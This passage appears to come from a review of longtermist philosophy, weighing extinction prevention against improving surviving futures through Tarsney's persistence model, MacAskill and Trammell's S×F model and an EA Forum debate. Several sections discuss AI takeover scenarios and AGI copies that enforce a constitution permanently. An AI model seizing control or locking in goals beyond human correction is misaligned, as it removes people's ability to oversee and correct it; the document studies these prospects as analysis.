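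Anthis calls the argument circular for this reason. People who doubt that survival is good mostly doubt that humanity will use its options well, so saying that our descendants will use this option well doesn't answer them. The argument from option value depends on people coming to have good values, though it was supposed to let us favour survival without first deciding whether they would.

The argument does require much less than full convergence. Our successors would only need to recognise a terrible future and care enough to stop it, even if they didn't know which future was best. The argument is therefore more useful against the fear of a hell that almost everyone would recognise than against the fear of a contented future that wastes most of its potential, because people living in that contented future might see nothing to correct.

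They would also need to act in time. Anthis points out that a civilisation spreading through space can't be switched off at will, and that people can't reduce the risk of extinction in one decade and then raise it again in the next if further research leads them to a different conclusion. He allows that option value would matter more if extinction threatened very soon and the people who prevented it would then have substantial control over what humanity did. It would also matter more if the main dangers came from outside, such as hostile aliens or evolutionary pressures, because successors could then have good values and still face a bad future they needed to change.

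## Judging whether improvements made now would last

A surviving civilisation may fall far short of the best feasible future, and people alive today may be unable to do much about it. According to the wash-out objection, the effects of what we do now will eventually disappear unless we go extinct. A reform that lasts three centuries, for example, affects a tiny part of a future that lasts a million years. So someone who puts Flourishing at 5% could still see little point in trying to raise it.

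The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that a change makes a lasting difference only if it persists and if things would otherwise have stayed as they were. Suppose a country gives animals legal rights in 2030. The law stops making a difference in 2080 if a later government repeals it then, or in 2060 if the country would have passed the same law that year anyway.

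Cosmic optimists should expect moral errors to wash out in the second way, because they think a decent civilisation that starts with worse values will reach the same place a little later. Early differences in values then matter only if they put a civilisation below the threshold of decency or lead to an early lock-in that stops people from correcting their mistakes.

A person can also expect wash-out without being an optimist, for example because they think competition makes all societies alike. But expecting history to be chaotic isn't enough reason to expect wash-out. Suppose a society's values get better or worse by one step each century, with equal probability. If we improve them by one step today, they will be one step better in expectation at every later date, even though nobody can predict where they will be. For the improvement to wash out, something has to pull values back towards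 where they would have been without it.

### Lasting gains and fading ones

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord pictures the future as a curve. Its height at any time is the value humanity is producing per year, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. If the average height is v and humanity lasts for T years, the total is v × T. The value of an action is the area between the curve with the action and the curve without it. The method requires adding up value from different times, so it doesn't suit views that put a ceiling on the total.

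Suppose humanity lasts a million years and produces one unit of value per year. A reform that makes life 1% better would add 0.01 units per year for as long as the effect lasts.

| What happens to the improvement | Total gain |
|---|---|
| It lasts for the whole future | 10,000 |
| It fades to a tenth of its strength and stays there | about 1,000 |
| It fades away, losing 0.1% of its remaining strength each year | about 10 |
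| It lasts, but would have happened anyway 200 years later | 2 |

The permanent improvement is worth a thousand times as much as the one that fades. Even a reform that made life 50% better for a thousand years would be worth only 500 units, a twentieth as much as a permanent improvement of 1%. So a small chance of permanence can matter more than everything else about a reform. If the improvement that fades had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, that chance alone would be worth 100 units.

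Ord thinks many apparently permanent improvements would have happened later anyway. A scientist who makes a discovery usually just makes it sooner than someone else would have. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably didn't change whether humanity would farm. An improvement is more likely to make a permanent difference if it saves something irreplaceable, or if it changes people's values shortly before a lock-in.

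For a cosmic optimist, better values now mainly make the good future arrive sooner. Suppose a civilisation produces 0.1 units of value a year until it adopts correct values, and 1 unit a year afterwards. Adopting them a century earlier adds 90 units, whether the civilisation lasts a million years or a billion. If the civilisation also ends a century earlier as a result, perhaps because dangerous technology arrives sooner, it loses 100 units, for a net loss of 10.

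Preventing an existential catastrophe has a lasting effect because the loss would be permanent by definition. In Ord's example, raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80. Making the whole future 1.25% better would be worth as much, but it is much harder to show that such an improvement would not have happened later anyway.

### How long a difference has to last

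Tarsney asks how persistent a difference must be before work to improve the long-term future does more good than ordinary charity. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years.

Tarsney deliberately uses a low estimate of the second option's effect. He assumes that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

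What happens after the thousand years can cancel the benefit. Civilisation might be destroyed later, in which case saving it earlier stops mattering. Or, if humanity had died out, another species or an alien civilisation might have taken its place. Tarsney calls these nullifying events and assumes that they occur at a constant average rate of r per year. The expected benefit is

p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

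where p is the change in the chance of survival, v(t) is the value per year of having a civilisation at time t, and e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by then.

He tries two versions of v(t). If humanity stays on Earth, v(t) remains at roughly its present level, about six billion years of healthy life per year, for up to 500 million years. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, v(t) grows roughly with the cube of time, because the settled region is an expanding sphere. In this version, each star supports 300 million people.

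The table gives the expected benefit of the long-term option as a multiple of the benefit from public health.

| Average time between nullifying events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

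If humanity settles space, the long-term option does better as long as nullifying events are more than about 7,400 years apart on average. If humanity stays on Earth, the average gap must be more than about 80 million years, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. Both results depend on his very low estimate of p. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and life on Earth became a hundred times as valuable, an average gap of about 170 years would be enough even without space settlement.

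Nobody knows which version is right, and uncertainty favours the long-term option because the possible benefits are so large. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events are at least a million years apart. The long-term option would still be worth at least 47 times as much as public health.

Tarsney is uneasy about this result because the money almost certainly makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and most of the expected benefit comes from unlikely scenarios in which it does. He concludes that the case for long-term work withstands the challenge if we maximise expected value, but that it may rely on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Some people think it is a mistake to base decisions on such probabilities.

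Tarsney suspects that the effects of reforming institutions or values disappear sooner than those of preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo such reforms or carry them out themselves. Suppose that, if humanity settles space, the effects of preventing extinction last a million years on average and those of improving values last 10,000. In his model, preventing extinction would then be worth about 14 million times as much, if the two were equally likely to succeed and had the same yearly benefit.

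This comparison assumes that effects disappear at a constant rate. Values and institutions have been easy to change so far, but the rate would fall close to zero if people found a way to make them permanent. The argument for improving the future therefore depends heavily on whether that could happen soon.

### Institutions that AI could make permanent

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that improvements made now could last. He accepts that civilisation has always been in flux but doesn't think this shows that it always will be, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles into one slot.

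Much of this change has causes that technology could remove. Rulers die, and they can't choose their successors' values or make institutions follow their wishes after death. Inventions and rebellions upset their plans. But people who didn't age could hold power indefinitely, and they might learn to keep their own beliefs from changing or to design loyal successors. Eventually there may be no important inventions left to make.

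The mechanism Forethought describes in most detail comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. The government could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and give it control of the police and the army, which by then consist of machines. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the government could check them against the original. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

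Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to it.

The plan depends on the government being able to give an AGI exactly the goal it wants. If the goal is slightly wrong, the copies will preserve the mistake and lock society into an outcome nobody intended. This matters for people who want to improve the future, because Forethought's argument requires effects that are predictable as well as lasting.

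A lock-in can also be limited to some features of society. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it as an event after which there is much less uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. For example, a constitution could permanently protect free debate and leave almost everything else open. An optimist who expects people to find the right values through debate might welcome that, but a constitution that permanently banned debate could ruin the future even on the optimist's view.

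### Star systems that are easy to defend

The other main mechanism, which doesn't need a world government, is that whoever settles a star system first may be able to keep it forever if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why they might be. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets from light-years away, while the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

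The first division of space could therefore determine who controls most resources for the rest of time, whether the most powerful groups claim them or the richest buy them at auction. Owners might trade later, but what each could buy would still depend on what they started with.

This could happen soon after an AI-driven surge in technology. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base on arrival.

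Secure borders would preserve the division of territory better than they would preserve anyone's values. A group that nobody could conquer might still change its values, or its descendants might. To prevent that, it would need something more, such as unageing leaders or institutions enforced by AI. A cosmic optimist could therefore accept that the division is permanent and still expect most owners to end up using their territory well. The division matters much more to someone who thinks different groups would never come to agree.

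### Earlier events that shape a later lock-in

Few people today will write an AGI's constitution or divide up the galaxies, but a change that won't last can still have a permanent effect if it influences a lock-in before it disappears. In the symposium that Tremlett organised in March 2025, MacAskill called this a "billiards dynamic", in which today's event influences a later one. For example, a law about the treatment of digital minds might last only 30 years, but could have a permanent effect if it were copied into a permanent constitution during that time.

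Power can also become permanent in stages, which MacAskill (2025) calls "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. For example, the leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their position for only ten years, but they could use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

For this to last forever, each stage has to be safer than the one before, not just longer. If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, they have about a one-in-three chance of surviving ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If that chance instead halves with every stage, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

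Forethought suggests that the American founders may turn out to have had this kind of permanent influence. Their constitution has helped liberal values last for over 250 years. If the United States were the first to build superintelligent AI and then used AGI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long run without having such technology themselves. But nobody in 1787 could have foreseen these later steps, so the example is better evidence that early events can have permanent effects than that people can aim for them.

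### Whether lock-in is likelier than extinction

MacAskill's main reason for expecting lock-in soon is that AGI may arrive soon and people who hold power usually try to keep it. In August 2025 he cited Metaculus forecasts that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He estimated that events this century would reduce the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third. He attributed most of this reduction to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

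Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, questioned this at the symposium. He thought efforts to improve values and institutions were far more vulnerable to wash-out than efforts to prevent extinction, unless lock-in occurred. So he asked MacAskill whether the case for improving the future depended on lock-in being likely in the near term.

MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely than extinction this century". He said it could happen through AGI-enforced institutions or easily defended star systems. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, but he said that a lot depended on what counted as lock-in and that he hadn't thought much about it. In January 2026, *Beyond Existential Risk* claimed, more cautiously than MacAskill, that lock-in was at least as likely as extinction.

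The two philosophers may have been comparing different things. In the same discussion, MacAskill put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth passes a point of no return this century at about 1–5%. He had in mind a disaster that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of technology ever evolves again. If extinction has to be that complete, lock-in can be more likely than extinction without being very likely. Lock-in is also a broad category that includes permanently fixing something that hardly affects the value of the future.

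The long-run value of preventing extinction also depends on whether the effects last. Mogensen noted that surviving this century secures the long-run future only if the risk then falls. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, it would survive only about ten more centuries on average, so preventing extinction once would do little for the very long run.

The effects of human extinction may also be less permanent than they seem. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were one-half, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth about 75%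 less than if nothing would replace us. Mogensen is more doubtful that another species would build a civilisation, because he finds it plausible that evolution rarely produces a culture like ours.

### What doubts about persistence support

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, it doesn't follow that we should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe, because some existential catastrophes, such as a worldwide tyranny, leave a civilisation in place. If the effects of political change always fade, the tyranny's effects will too, and there is no special long-term reason to prevent it.

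The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover that leaves an AI civilisation behind. To say this would be worse in the long run, we have to predict how good that civilisation would be compared with ours. Anyone who thinks such predictions are hopeless can't make an exception for this one. So wash-out supports preventing the end of civilisation, but not the work on controlling AI that many people concerned with existential risk consider most important.

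One reply is that the AI systems might not be conscious. Their civilisation could then be worth nothing, and the takeover would be extinction in the sense used here. At the symposium, David Manheim thought a takeover by AI without feelings was the most likely default. But this reply also requires a prediction about the very long run, namely that the systems would remain unconscious and never create conscious beings for as long as their civilisation lasted.

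One could also argue that human civilisations are much more like one another than like anything AI would build, so an AI takeover would have lasting effects even if human politics didn't. MacAskill answers that futures under human control could still differ enormously in value. He sees no strong reason to have a view about whether an AI civilisation would be worse than ours while having no view about whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

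Human-only convergence would provide such a reason, because it would then matter permanently whether humans stayed in control, but not which humans did. Someone who believed in it could consistently want to prevent an AI takeover and ignore other ways of improving the future. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think human-only convergence is less likely than either broad convergence, in which case many AI civilisations would do well too, or no convergence, in which case it would matter a great deal which humans were in charge.

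## Choosing between preventing extinction and improving the future that follows

If some improvements would last, a person who cares about the long run has to divide her effort between making them and preventing extinction. The best split depends partly on her estimate of Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity avoids an existential catastrophe.

### Estimating Flourishing from its parts

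She could list the ways a surviving civilisation might turn out, give each a probability and a value, multiply the two, and add up the results. The figures in this table are illustrative, not published estimates.

| How the future turns out | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Full convergence | 5% × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 85% × 0.95 = 0.8075 |
| Partial convergence, with trade | 20% × 0.3 = 0.06 | 10% × 0.5 = 0.05 |
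| Neither | 75% × 0.01 = 0.0075 | 5% × 0.01 = 0.0005 |
| Flourishing | about 0.12 | about 0.86 |

The totals differ mainly because the optimist thinks full convergence is 17 times as likely as the pessimist does. If the pessimist adopted the optimist's value for partial convergence, 0.5 instead of 0.3, her total would rise only to 0.155.

Even so, trade supplies more than half of the pessimist's total. If threats cut the value of partial convergence to 0.01, her estimate would halve, to about 0.06, while the optimist's would fall by only about 6%. The table also leaves out futures worse than extinction. If the futures in the "neither" row were worth −0.2 on average, the pessimist's total would be slightly below zero.

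### Surviving multiplied by Flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell combine Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F) in a simple model:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

To get this result, they assume that a future in which humanity survives this century but dies out later is worth almost nothing, since nearly all the possible value lies further ahead. They also assume that present actions don't change the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance multiplies every option's value by the same number, so it can't affect which option is best.

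MacAskill and Trammell count a future as an existential catastrophe if its value is within 0.001 of zero. If Common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001 on a linear view, as in one of the earlier examples, a world of a hundred billion happy people counts as failing to survive. They admit that their dividing line can be unintuitive, since it also puts some AI takeovers and coups under Surviving and others under Flourishing, but they couldn't find a better one.

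The table applies the model to a pessimist and an optimist who agree that the chance of survival is 80%.

| | Pessimist (F = 0.1) | Optimist (F = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Loss from not surviving, (1 − S) × F | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Loss from not flourishing, S × (1 − F) | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Gain from one more percentage point of S | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Gain from one more percentage point of F | 0.008 | 0.008 |

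For the pessimist, the loss from not flourishing is 36 times the loss from not surviving, so eliminating every risk to survival would do as much good as raising Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125. For the optimist, the loss from not flourishing is less than half the loss from not surviving. In this model, the larger loss always comes from whichever of S and F is lower.

The size of a loss doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce. A percentage point of Flourishing is worth 0.008 to both people, because they agree about S, but a point of Surviving is worth nine times as much to the optimist as to the pessimist. The pessimist should work on Flourishing unless a point of it costs more than eight times as much as a point of Surviving. If it costs twenty times as much, she should work on preventing extinction. The optimist should work on preventing extinction unless a point of Flourishing costs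 less than eight-ninths as much as a point of Surviving.

The share of each problem solved may be a better unit than percentage points, and MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare solving 1% of each. For the pessimist, closing 1% of the gap between F and its maximum adds 0.0072, while removing 1% of the risk to survival adds 0.0002, so the ratio is again 36. This comparison makes sense if a given amount of effort tends to solve the same share of a problem, whatever the problem's size.

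But effort might instead increase S or F in proportion to its present value. Raising F by 1%, from 0.1 to 0.101, does exactly as much good as raising S by 1%, from 0.8 to 0.808. On this assumption, pessimism gives no reason to prefer small improvements in Flourishing, though it does mean there is more room for large ones, since F could grow tenfold and S by at most a quarter.

Non-flourishing is between about 2 and 9,801 times as large a problem as non-survival, over the range of estimates that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable. The low figure assumes 0.65 for survival (S) and 0.5 for flourishing (F), and the high one assumes 0.99 and 0.01. They suggest a factor of about 100, which depends on their pessimism about flourishing.

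### The worlds that need saving

The model also assumes that preventing extinction would save a future of average value. Trammell has argued that this future would probably be worse than average, because a world that needs saving from extinction is likely to have other problems.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run one, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. Before any rescue, we expect Flourishing of 10%. If we then learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, the probability that the world is badly run rises to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The expected Flourishing of the world we saved is

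(0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.19) = 0.019

So preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be worth.

An optimist who expects even badly run societies to improve would make a much smaller correction. If Flourishing were 90% in both kinds of world, learning that a world needed saving would not change the estimate. This argument therefore strengthens the pessimist's reasons for preferring Flourishing but gives her no way to persuade the optimist.

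A different correlation could raise the value of preventing extinction. Nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computing power can produce. If it can produce a great deal, AI will become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same machines. MacAskill and Trammell think this consideration is weaker than the one about badly run worlds, though they call the question debatable.

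### Bostrom's rule of thumb

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls it at best a rule of thumb, because there are moral aims besides preventing disaster (quoted in Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*).

The rule ignores differences between okay outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this would be reasonable if possible futures were all-or-nothing, a condition it calls Dichotomy. Almost every future would then be worth either close to nothing or a very large amount, and no action could produce a future in between. If people could change the odds of a valuable future, and differences within each group were small, the best action would be very close to the one that most reduced existential risk.

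Cosmic optimism supports an all-or-nothing distribution of value, since it implies that civilisations above a threshold of decency all end up near the top. But a pessimist could also accept this distribution and think that most surviving civilisations end up near zero. Under the rule, she should then try to improve people's values, because she would count a contented but nearly worthless future as an existential catastrophe.

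To show what the rule can miss, the paper divides the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x marks their values if someone takes the action, and b their values if she wastes her time or money instead. Then:

benefit = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second term is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe happens. Bostrom's rule works if the actions with the greatest total benefit always have nearly the greatest existential impact.

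The future's value may not be all-or-nothing, because different groups may divide up its resources. Suppose that the best use of resources is vastly better than any other, and that groups pursuing it control 30% of the galaxies. On a linear view, the future is then worth about 0.3, which an all-or-nothing distribution rules out. Raising their share to 31% would add about 0.01 without preventing any drastic loss. An optimist can answer that the other groups would eventually pursue the best use too. This requires nearly every group with substantial resources, not just the average one, to be above the threshold.

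Uncertainty is another reason to think that efforts to improve the future could matter, even if you don't reject the all-or-nothing view. Suppose you give a 50% probability to that view, on which every future is worth either 0 or 1, and 50% to the view that the values of futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. You should then give a 40% probability to a future worth between 0.1 and 0.9.

The all-or-nothing view could still dominate the decision if the stakes were much higher when it was true. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds this reply weak because it depends on disputed ways of comparing stakes across moral theories, and because none of the usual methods makes the best future better under a view with a ceiling on value than it would be without the ceiling.

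### A world government that prevents extinction

In the paper's main example, advanced biological weapons will soon let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time.

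Let the expected value of the future without this government, if humanity survives, be 1 unit. Ignoring other risks, P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 1 to 0.95:

- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- total: −0.04

Bostrom's rule recommends the government, although its creation would make the future worse in expectation.

Optimism about the value of the future isn't enough to justify the world government, because the 5% loss is a share of whatever the future would otherwise be worth. On the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, the total is negative for both the pessimist and the optimist, at −0.004 if Flourishing is 0.1 and −0.036 if it is 0.9.

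An optimist would therefore probably question whether the loss would last. If later generations recognised and corrected the government's faults, the 5% loss might apply to only a thousandth of the future. The trajectory impact would then be −0.00005, and forming the government would be clearly right. If value arrives at a constant rate, the benefit outweighs the harm as long as the loss lasts for less than a fifth of the future. If the loss will either be permanent or soon disappear, the optimist needs to put the chance of permanence below 20% to favour forming the government.

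But an authoritarian government might also remove what the optimist relies on to correct mistakes. If she expects people to find good values through open debate, and thinks the government has a 10% chance of ending that debate forever, the future's expected value could fall by up to a tenth, which is worse than the 5% loss in the original example. An optimist who expects people to find the truth even by reflecting alone has less to fear, so two people with the same estimate of Flourishing could make opposite choices.

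### What counts as extinction

The EA Forum, an online forum for people who try to do as much good as possible, held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants voted on whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive".

Here "our" referred to all intelligent life from Earth. As Tremlett, who ran the event, explained, if conscious AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives, that would not count as extinction. Participants' estimates of the risk differed enormously, partly because they classified AI takeovers differently:

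- Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at well under 1%. He found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors.
- MacAskill's estimate was the 1–5% mentioned earlier, for a disaster after which civilisation never returns to Earth.
- Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, put it at about 90% if there is no well-enforced moratorium. He thought that the AI systems that replaced us probably wouldn't count as life or matter morally.

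Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, guessed that an AI takeover would have only about a one-in-three chance of killing almost all humans within a century, so he asked whether a takeover that left many people alive would count as extinction. Tremlett later suggested that the answer should depend on whether the AI systems were conscious or morally valuable. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) that this builds a moral judgement into the question, so people with different values could permanently disagree about whether extinction had happened.

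The definition of survival alone can change which problem looks larger. Suppose an optimist expects a 1% chance of literal extinction, a 19% chance that AI takes over and creates nothing of value, and an 80% chance of a human future worth 0.9. If she counts the takeover as a failure to survive, the chance of survival (S) is 0.8 and the value of the future given survival (F) is 0.9. She loses 0.18 from not surviving and 0.08 from not flourishing.

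If only literal extinction counts as not surviving, S is 0.99 and F falls to about 0.73, because the surviving futures now include the worthless takeovers. The loss from not surviving is then about 0.007, and the loss from not flourishing is 0.27. Her beliefs about what will happen and the expected value of the future, 0.72, haven't changed, but much of what she would now call improving the future consists of preventing an AI takeover.

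MacAskill expected this confusion. He wrote on the forum that most AI safety work falls on the "improving the future" side, which is very different from how people usually describe it. People could therefore vote for improving the future without being pessimistic about it.

The risk estimates also affect the pessimist's choice. If she accepts Colbourn's figure and counts the resulting AI civilisation as worthless, S is 0.1. With F also at 0.1, she loses the same amount, 0.09, from each problem. This is why MacAskill says in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

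Some people can choose without estimating Flourishing. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, doesn't think it is good to create happy people for their own sake, but wants things to go well for whoever will exist. On his view, extinction harms the billions of people who would die in it, but a bad future could harm vastly more, so he leaned towards improving the future. MacAskill replied that nearly anything we do changes who will exist, so we probably can't benefit particular future people either. St Jules answered that some versions of his view avoid this problem by comparing how well off different possible people would be.

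### How many people already care

A large problem may still be a poor choice if many people are already working on it. MacAskill expects much more effort to go into survival than into flourishing, because people don't want themselves or their families to die.

MacAskill supports this by noting that the United States government values preventing one death at about $10 million. Applied to the whole population, that figure implies that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. He doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he thinks the figure shows a hidden demand for safety that would emerge as the dangers became more obvious. He sees almost no such demand for making sure people put distant galaxies to their best use.

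Tremlett doubted that the government's figure could support this conclusion, because officials use it to compare much smaller risks. The government would spend far more to free a few hostages, and probably neglects cheap ways of saving lives. One of MacAskill's readers said that people fight ageing less hard than their fear of death might suggest. Ageing kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else, yet people may spend more on their local sports teams than on research to prevent it. These examples suggest that society may continue to neglect survival even when the danger is well known.

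People also may not be neglecting the quality of the future, since political movements of every kind try to steer society towards what they consider better values. The philosopher Derek Shiller replied that most of these movements assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past 50 years. Few people study how to manage a period when AI can do most work, although decisions made then might be permanent.

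Competition for power could make some work on improving the long-run future less neglected than it looks. Tyler John described changing the future's trajectory as a long-term power grab by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. He thought there would be less competition over changes that don't redistribute power until much later, because powerful people mostly want it soon. Ozzie Gooen worried about publicly promoting such projects, because capturing another 5% of the universe for utilitarian aims would leave 5% less for everyone else.

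### Whether anyone knows how to improve the future

Many participants who favoured preventing extinction accepted that improving the future could be very important but doubted that people could do it. David Manheim (2025) argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that we know the most likely causes of existential catastrophe and some ways to reduce the danger, at least by not creating it ourselves. There are many more ways a surviving society could develop, and we understand them less well. He thinks most attempts to improve the distant future would help in many plausible scenarios and do harm in many others, and that we don't know which scenarios are more likely.

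Nick Laing, another forum user, pointed to successful reforms such as the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the ban on poison gas. The reformers improved the future by changing the laws and customs of their own time. Laing supported more work of this kind but was sceptical of plans that produced no concrete change in the present. These cases show that deliberate campaigns can do good for generations, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can choose a change whose benefits will last for millions of years.

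Tyler John thought AI could make such changes predictable. If people understood the goals of extremely powerful AI agents, and those goals never changed unpredictably, people could predict what the agents would do with the future. Manheim replied that giving AI the right goals is the alignment problem, which most people consider closer to preventing existential catastrophe than to improving the future. He also thought that, without much more progress, powerful agents with simple goals would almost certainly lead to disaster. So John's proposal might make it possible to improve the future, but only after people had solved alignment, which is one of the main problems of survival.

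MacAskill regards tractability as the weakest part of his argument. People can often reduce extinction risk on their own, for example by stockpiling protective equipment, building bunkers or developing ultraviolet lights that kill germs in the air, but rules for space settlement or the rights of digital minds require many governments to agree. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has transformed society, so early work may be irrelevant. A new field may also take years to produce anything useful, which could be too late if superintelligent AI arrives soon.

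He nevertheless gives several reasons to think the work isn't hopeless. If each doubling of the resources spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it, each doubling solves only a hundredth of a problem that is ten times less tractable. Solving a tenth of the harder problem would then take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original resources. MacAskill and Trammell think few problems are much harder than this, apart from those that are impossible in principle or that nobody has any idea how to begin solving.

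MacAskill gives more weight to the history of AI safety. In its early years he was very sceptical of the field, which had almost no organisations to work for or donate to. Later, researchers found more promising approaches, AI systems became available to study, and people founded organisations. He hopes the same will happen with efforts to improve the future. People could begin with smaller versions of the problems, such as deciding what values to give current AI systems or who may mine asteroids. These decisions might set precedents for much larger ones.

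These arguments are a better reply to the worry that progress will be slow than to Manheim's worry that it will be in the wrong direction. If an action has a 55% chance of making the future better by some amount and a 45% chance of making it worse by the same amount, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. At 50–50 the expected benefit is zero, however much money people spend. The history of AI safety may also be a favourable example, since people more easily remember the fields that became productive than the ones that didn't.

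Preventing extinction could also do harm, because the future that follows could be bad. One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* argued that improving the future is therefore a more robustly good aim. Another replied that this is true of the aim but not of particular ways to pursue it, such as giving rights to digital beings, who might then outvote humans.

MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving the future is 10–100 times as neglected as preventing existential catastrophe but 10–100 times less tractable, and conclude that these factors roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this would make scale the deciding factor, and they put the difference in scale at about 100 to 1 in favour of improving the future. But they conclude, much more cautiously, that the two kinds of work are at least "in the same ballpark of priority".

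The result is sensitive to their guesses. Suppose work to improve the future is 10 times as neglected as work on survival but only a hundredth as tractable. The pessimist in the table, whose ratio is 36, should still value it at 36 × 10/100, or 3.6 times as much as work on survival. If it were only a thousandth as tractable, that would fall to 0.36, and she should switch to survival. For the optimist, whose ratio is about 0.44, work on the future is worth less than a twentieth as much as work on survival even under the first assumption.

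### Acting as if broad convergence were true

How a pessimist should act also depends on the scenarios in which her actions could do the most good. She may think broad convergence is unlikely but still base most of her decisions on the possibility that it happens, because the future would be worth much more if it did.

Suppose she gives broad convergence a 10% probability, with a Flourishing of 0.3 because the right conditions may not be met. She gives no convergence a 90% probability, with a Flourishing of 0.001. Her overall estimate is about 0.03, which is very pessimistic. Now suppose she can raise the chance of survival by one percentage point:

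| | Probability | Gain if true | Contribution to the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad convergence | 10% | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| No convergence | 90% | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 | 0.000009 |

About 97% of the expected benefit comes from the scenario she considers unlikely. The same is true of anything that improves the future by a fixed proportion in both scenarios.

This reasoning underlies Moorhouse and MacAskill's preference for broad convergence over seeking personal power. It doesn't make broad convergence more probable, and a pessimist can accept it and remain a pessimist. But it gives her a reason to choose actions that would do a lot of good if broad convergence were true, such as preserving the conditions under which people can find the right values.

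The argument would be much weaker if some action, such as gaining enormous power, could make a future without convergence many times more valuable.

### What each view recommends

A bold optimist, who expects almost any surviving civilisation to reach a near-best future, should focus on preventing extinction. She has no long-term reason to care who writes the rules for space settlement, since she expects whoever settles space to end up using it well. A more modest optimist, who thinks convergence on a good future depends on certain conditions, should also protect those conditions. She should oppose permanent dictatorship and early lock-in, even when they don't threaten human life, but she needn't worry much about which of several decent societies becomes the most powerful.

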